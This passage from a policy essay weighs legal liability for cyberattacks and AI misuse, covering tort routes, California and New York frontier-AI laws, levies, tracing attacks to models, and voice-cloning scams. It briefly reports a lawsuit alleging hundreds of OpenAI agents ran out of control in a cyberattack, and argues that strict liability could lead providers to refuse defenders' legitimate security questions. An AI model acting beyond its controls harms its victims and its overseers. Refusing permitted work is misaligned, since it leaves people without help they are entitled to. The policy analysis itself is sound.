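*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. The benefit was smaller when they invested under outside pressure. Organisations under pressure may have bought what the rules required instead of what they needed, or those that invested voluntarily may have been better managed.

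Cyber insurers could in theory charge careless companies more. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, read policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers adjusted their prices for a customer's security measures, but others charged a flat rate or based the price on little more than the customer's size and industry. A hospital that pays the same premium whether or not it installs security patches gets no financial reward from its insurer for installing them. The study examined prices, not break-ins, so it does not estimate how many attacks insurance prevents.

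None of these studies tests a rule that makes companies refund victims of cyber attacks. They make it plausible that pressuring companies helps somewhat, and that the effects depend on what the rule requires them to do.

### One flaw under three rules

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 clinics store patient records in the same program. The maker releases a patch for a serious flaw, and attackers use the patch to work out how to break in. If nobody takes precautions, they break into 200 clinics, and each break-in costs patients a total of $100,000.

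The maker could spend $3 million on automatic updates, which would prevent 75% of the harm. Or each clinic could spend $5,000 on having someone install the patch quickly, which would prevent 80%. Patients can't install the patch, so they can't stop the break-ins.

| Who pays for the harm | What that party invests in | Spending ($m) | Remaining harm ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Nothing that stops the break-ins | 0 | 20 | 20 |
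| Clinics | Installing the patch by hand | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Maker | Automatic updates | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Charging the maker is the cheapest option here, although it leaves slightly more harm than charging the clinics. Doing both would cost more than it saves because, once updates are automatic, installing the patch by hand would cost $5,000 and save each clinic's patients $4,000 on average.

If the clinics had to pay, they would do better to buy a program with automatic updates, even if it cost each clinic $3,000 more. But a clinic may not be able to tell which program is safer, so the maker has little reason to offer a safer one. The difference between the rules also grows if many clinics have no technical staff. If half of them never install the patch, the total under the clinic-pays rule rises from $9 million to $14.5 million.

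Charging the maker has its own problems. A volunteer who wrote the program won't have the $3 million. If the maker is a company, a clinic that pays for none of the harm has less reason to leave automatic updates on. EU law partly addresses this. The clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce the compensation a maker owes a patient under the Product Liability Directive, but national law may let the maker recover some of the money from the clinic.

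A maker also can't fix a clinic's weak password or badly divided network. Clinics need a reason to fix those themselves, such as a minimum standard of care that covers every clinic.

### Rare and very large attacks

Liability works worst for the attacks that could do the most damage. Suppose a power company has $5 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that would cause $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its expected loss is at most $5 million a year. A measure that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $25 million of expected harm but save the company at most $2.5 million, so liability alone wouldn't give it enough reason to buy the measure.

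Compensation also comes too late for someone who dies in a blackout. And because such attacks are so rare, a company could neglect its security for decades without paying anything.

The usual reply is that governments can set standards and inspect companies before anything goes wrong. An inspector can require the $10 million measure regardless of the company's assets and check that its backups work. Standards and liability can also support each other. In the EU, breaking a security requirement makes it easier for a victim to win in court.

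Standards have weaknesses too. The regulator has to know which measures work, and a company may do only what the inspector checks. Standards also take effect slowly. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements won't apply for another year, while open-weight models have recently been only about half a year behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

Old equipment is a larger gap. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover products that reached the market before it applied. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report attacks on older products, but its other requirements cover products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. Power grids and water systems may run such equipment for decades.

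Rules for operators can cover this equipment regardless of when it was sold, because they apply to the service it supports. But Rescorla notes that many critical systems are short of money and staff. A small water company may need public funding before it can make the changes an inspector asks for.

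## Making AI providers liable for misuse

In Britain, the father who heard his daughter's cloned voice would get most of his money back without having to show that anyone had been careless. His bank would refund him and collect half from the bank that held the mule account. A matching rule for AI would make the voice-cloning service pay a share. But while payment records identify both banks, a phone call leaves no record of which company's model produced the voice, and the father may never learn that it was cloned.

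Governments could make AI providers pay in four main ways, which differ mostly in what somebody has to prove:

| Route | Who acts | What they have to prove | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim sues | The provider had a duty to take care, took too little, and caused the harm by doing so | Compensation |
| Strict liability | The victim sues | The provider's model caused the harm | Compensation |
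| Statutory duty with fines | A regulator or attorney general | The provider broke the duty | Usually nothing |
| Levy or no-fault insurance | The victim applies to a fund or insurer | The loss happened and is of a kind the scheme covers | A payment, perhaps with a limit |

### Negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of American civil liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that victims would probably have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Carelessness is difficult to show while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves.

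Scam victims face a further obstacle because American negligence law generally compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. The father might have no claim for his $5,000 even if the cloning service had been careless. A patient injured because ransomware delayed an operation would have a better chance of compensation.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to take care that their models don't behave like criminals. For example, a customer could then sue if a developer's carelessness led its AI sales agent to defraud him. It is less clear that this would help someone defrauded by a human criminal who used a model that worked as its developer intended.

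Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected AI companies' attempts to use this defence for chatbots.

### Strict liability and the pending bills

Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI providers strictly liable if the courts consider AI socially useful. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for shootings, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses the gun.

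Legislatures could change that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers of the most powerful general models strictly liable for catastrophes, whether or not they were careless. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold all the evidence.

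The bill would not help most scam victims. The FBI recorded $893 million in total AI-related losses in 2025, less than the bill's threshold for a single model.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill in the US Senate, would treat AI systems as products. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a developer would be liable for a defective or unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer had exercised "all possible care", unless somebody had substantially modified the system. Legislators introduced AI product liability bills in Vermont (*H.792*) and Maryland (*House Bill 712*) in 2026.

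Product liability is a poor fit for misuse because the victim usually has to show that the product was defective. A model that writes a polite, persuasive email for a scammer is hard to call defective, since it does the same for everyone else. If a model writes ransomware on request, its lack of a safeguard could more plausibly count as a defect. Product liability also covers only things that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan notes that it therefore wouldn't apply if hackers stole a model and used it.

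Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse.

### What the statutes require now

California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models require companies to plan for disasters but don't compensate victims. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. BillTrack50 puts the maximum penalty at $1 million.

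The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out nearly all misuse so far. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the 2025 espionage campaign, a human operator approved the break-ins, so a similar attack might not count even if it caused billions of dollars in damage.

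New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments in March aligned the Act with California's law and let New York's financial regulator write further rules. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and victims cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

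These laws may still help victims indirectly. If a company promises in its published plan to monitor accounts for hacking and then doesn't, a victim could use the plan as evidence that the company was careless.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to AI software too, but it doesn't cover money that a victim sends to a scammer.

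American officials are also using older consumer protection laws. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, such as false claims about safeguards. It can also act against unfair practices if it shows substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. That test is similar to the misuse-use tradeoff. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

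### A fund for victims

A levy would avoid arguments about fault. AI providers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the fund would pay victims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes quick payment as the main attraction of such no-fault schemes. Compulsory insurance could work the same way, but only if it paid regardless of fault. Ordinary liability insurance pays when the provider is legally responsible, so victims would have to prove just as much as they would without it.

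The hard decision is which losses the fund should cover. If it paid only for AI-enabled scams, the father would have to prove that the voice he heard was cloned. If it paid for every scam, AI companies would also pay for scams that needed only a telephone and a convincing story. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government compensation scheme should be limited to injuries from AI.

A flat levy would also charge careful and careless providers the same rate, so neither would gain anything by improving its safeguards. The fund could instead charge providers according to the harm done with their models, but it would have to trace each crime to a model. New York's amended law already requires large developers to pay for their own supervision, so collecting a levy would be much easier than dividing it fairly among providers.

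### Tracing an attack to a model

Providers of closed models can sometimes trace an attack through their usage records, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign. But a victim who wanted to sue would have to guess which provider was involved and get a court order for its records.

If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no records of what he did. Ramakrishnan warns that this could reward companies for releasing models in the riskier way, because a victim will find it harder to connect an attack to a model whose weights anyone can download. Unlike strict liability, negligence law partly corrects this, since a court could find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

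Anderljung and Hazell suggest two ways to make tracing easier. A provider could add a hidden statistical pattern to its model's text, although a criminal might remove it by having another model reword the text. It could also keep a database of everything the model produces, which police with a warrant could search for a match. The database would raise privacy concerns and sometimes produce false matches. Neither method helps with a cloned voice on a phone call that nobody recorded.

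### Showing that the model made a difference

Even a victim who identifies the model has to show that the crime wouldn't have succeeded without it. In a negligence case, the victim must also show that the crime would have failed if the provider had been careful. A company that skipped a safety test could argue that the test wouldn't have found the problem.

Courts usually ask whether the victim's account is more likely than not, and that standard works badly when attackers can switch models. Suppose a provider carelessly leaves a filter off, and 100 criminals each use its model to steal $5,000. The table shows what the provider would pay, depending on how many of them could have succeeded with another model:

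| Would have succeeded anyway | Harm the carelessness caused | Chance that it caused a given victim's loss | What the provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $125,000 | 25% | Nothing |
| 40 | $300,000 | 60% | $500,000 |

If 75 attackers switch successfully, every victim loses in court and the provider pays too little, but if only 40 do, every victim wins and the provider pays too much. A court could match the payments to the harm by awarding each victim 25% of the loss in the first case and 60% in the second. To do that, it would need to know how many attackers switch successfully, which nobody knows.

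American judges sometimes relax the rules for proving causation. In one case, Judge Guido Calabresi, who had earlier developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, ruled that a jury may conclude that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. This would help a hospital sue a provider that had left out a standard filter against hacking.

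Courts took another approach to DES, a drug that many companies made. Victims who couldn't identify which company's pills had harmed them could recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This would be a poor rule for AI because the pills were much the same whoever made them, while models have very different safeguards. A popular provider with strict filters would pay more than a small one with none.

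### The criminal's own choice

A provider can also argue that the criminal caused the harm by choosing to commit the crime. American courts don't always accept this argument. If somebody's conduct is careless because of the risk of a crime, the crime doesn't excuse the carelessness. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation with a stock of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. But courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences.

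An AI model that can take over a company's network resembles anthrax more than a model that writes emails does. The provider's knowledge also matters. A company that tests a model's hacking skills before release knows that some customers will try to misuse them, but that doesn't mean it should have recognised a particular hacker.

The lawsuits over users' crimes mostly concern violence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence may be harder to use in the case described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, where the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT wrote a woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband. If so, the intention was clear from the conversation itself, whereas a scammer who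 asks for an ordinary email reveals much less.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* covers a nonprofit's lawsuit over a cyberattack in July 2026. The nonprofit blames hundreds of OpenAI's own agents, which it says the company knew were out of control. Because the case involves no outside criminal, a victory for the nonprofit wouldn't settle who pays when a customer is the attacker.

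### Who would pay and who would escape

The best argument for liability is that providers design the safeguards and see patterns that no single victim can, and the largest ones can afford to pay damages. Lawsuits can also bring out facts that regulators don't have. For example, several suits over suicides allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. But Ramakrishnan points out that liability gives companies a reason not to look for risks, because their test results can become evidence against them. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate risks.

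Liability would be much easier to enforce against some providers than others. An American court can order a Chinese developer to pay, but may have no way to collect the money. If American providers respond to lawsuits by restricting their models, attackers and honest customers can both move to foreign or open-weight ones. Similarly, British scam payments to foreign accounts grew after banks tightened controls at home. The shift would be harder to stop with AI, because people can keep using a model they have already downloaded even if a later law forbids it.

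The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to cover open-weight models by making their developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. It also covers every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development", including one whose model others copied by distillation. Read literally, this could make an American company pay for an attack that used a Chinese model distilled from its own, even if the company had tried to prevent the copying. However, the bill excludes developers whose contribution was too remote.

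Strict liability could also hurt defenders. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. A strictly liable provider would pay for the theft but receive only a small part of the benefit that honest students get from the lessons. It would therefore have a reason to teach less, or to refuse the security questions that defenders ask. Under a negligence rule, it could keep answering as long as the benefits justified the risk. That rule also gives a company more reason to guard against a catastrophe it couldn't fully pay for, since good precautions might spare it from paying at all.

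### Why voice cloning is a stronger case

Voice-cloning companies are much easier to hold responsible for misuse than the makers of general models. Ramakrishnan observes that the makers of narrow models can more easily foresee misuse, because their products do only a few things. A voice-cloning company can expect some customers to impersonate other people. It can also ask for proof that the speaker consented, while the makers of a general model have no equally simple test for every email or piece of code the model writes.

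The check might be cheap under the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the check costs $2 per customer and each successful scam takes $5,000. If it stopped every scam, it would be worth having when more than 1 in 2,500 customers would otherwise commit one. If it prevented only a quarter of the scams, because some criminals fooled it and others switched to another service, the threshold would be 1 in 625. A service that skipped the check would look careless if its share of scammers was anywhere near 1 in 625.

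Liability still wouldn't stop most cloned-voice scams if free models worked nearly as well as paid ones, and the father would have trouble tracing the clone and recovering a purely financial loss. Liability would mainly stop companies from selling clones for profit without asking whose voice they were copying.

Current laws and bills largely don't cover voice-cloning tools used in scams. California's law covers only general models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than a voice-cloning model needs. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses the same threshold and excludes models built for a single task. These limits make sense for preventing catastrophes, but they leave out the companies whose liability for scams is easiest to justify.

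### A limited duty

A government could instead require reasonable safeguards, identity checks for risky uses, and incident reports, and hold providers liable only if they breach those duties. Voice-cloning services would have to confirm the speaker's consent, record which account made each clone, and act when a bank reports a scam. Providers of general-purpose models would have to check the identity of users who want help writing exploits and monitor accounts for attacks, but they wouldn't have to guess the purpose of every email users ask for help with.

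A regulator could enforce these duties without tracing a particular crime. It would only have to show, for example, that a service had sold clones without checking consent. To compensate victims as well, the law could let a bank that refunds a customer recover some of the money from a service that broke its duty. The bank would still have to trace the clone, but it has more staff for that than the father does, and it could combine evidence from many customers.

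As with the American chip-card rule, a company that had done everything on the list would gain little by doing more. Haykel discusses giving companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. That immunity could make this problem worse if the required safeguards became outdated. If the law also imposed a general duty of reasonable care alongside the list, courts could expect better safeguards as they became available. Developers of open-weight models would have to meet their duties before release, since they can't check or ban users afterwards.

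Incident reports should also cover much smaller harms than those covered by the California law. A report on every confirmed extortion or large fraud would show which safeguards had failed. If police also recorded which models criminals had used before their arrest, and whether another provider had already refused to help them, courts could start to estimate how often an attacker blocked by one provider succeeds with another.
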